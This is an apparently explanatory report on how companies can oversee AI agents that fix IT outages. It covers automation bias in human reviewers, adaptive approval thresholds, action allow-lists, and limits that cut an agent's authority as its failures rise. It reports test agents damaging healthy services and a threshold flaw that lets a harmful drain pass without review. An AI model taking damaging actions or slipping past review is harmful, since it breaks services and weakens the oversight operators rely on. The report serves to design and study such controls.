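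Busy engineers may not catch most mistakes. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examined accidents involving cars, aircraft and air defence, and concluded that overreliance on automation can lead knowledgeable people to make obvious errors. Reed cites a 2025 study in which nurses performed 53% to 67% better with AI when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The gap was narrower when the AI explained the data without making a recommendation. An agent could therefore show engineers its evidence before its proposed change.

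Human approval suits companies with experienced reviewers and a manageable number of proposals, particularly for changes that are hard to reverse, such as switching a bank to its standby database. It works much less well in a fast-moving outage with dozens of proposals. Dai and colleagues address this with software that sends fewer decisions to people when the on-call team is busy and the diagnosis is clear. This reduced the share of decisions sent to people from 43.8% under a fixed threshold to 36.5%, and false remediations also fell slightly. In a major outage, however, the team is busiest when a confident diagnosis is most likely to be wrong, so a company should cap how far the software can relax its threshold.

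An agent can be restricted to a short list of allowed actions without making it wait for human review. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, restricting the model to five types of action raised its recovery rate from 64% to 78% and lowered the share of healthy services it damaged from 25.6% to 14.2%. Adding the simulation and human review raised recovery to 87.4% and reduced the damage to 5.2%, but people had to review 35% of actions. At the strictest setting, the rate of harm fell below 2%, but people had to review 80% of actions and only 65% of trials recovered within the five-minute limit.

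These results come from one application, five kinds of fault and a model about as capable as GPT-4, so the exact percentages will not carry over to current agents. The method is also risky in a major outage because it judges each proposed change partly by comparing its likely damage with that of the worst alternative. If every option is dangerous, a drain that would do half as much damage as the worst option just meets the default threshold and goes ahead without review. A company would also need an absolute limit on damage.

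The list used in these tests included restarts and drains, so it still allowed a good deal of harm. During a major outage, a shorter list would be safer, limited to changes that are easy to reverse, such as clearing a cache or returning one setting to its previous value. This suits a small company with one engineer on call at night, because the agents can continue routine repairs while the engineer works on the main fault. It works best when the faults are familiar and the system's telemetry is still reliable.

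A large company can base the list on results. Malik describes limits that automatically reduce an agent's authority over a category of incident when its failure rate in that category gets too high. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system switches to giving advice, and engineers make the changes. A company with only a few incidents in each category would have too little data for this, so it would have to base its list on how easily it can undo each action.
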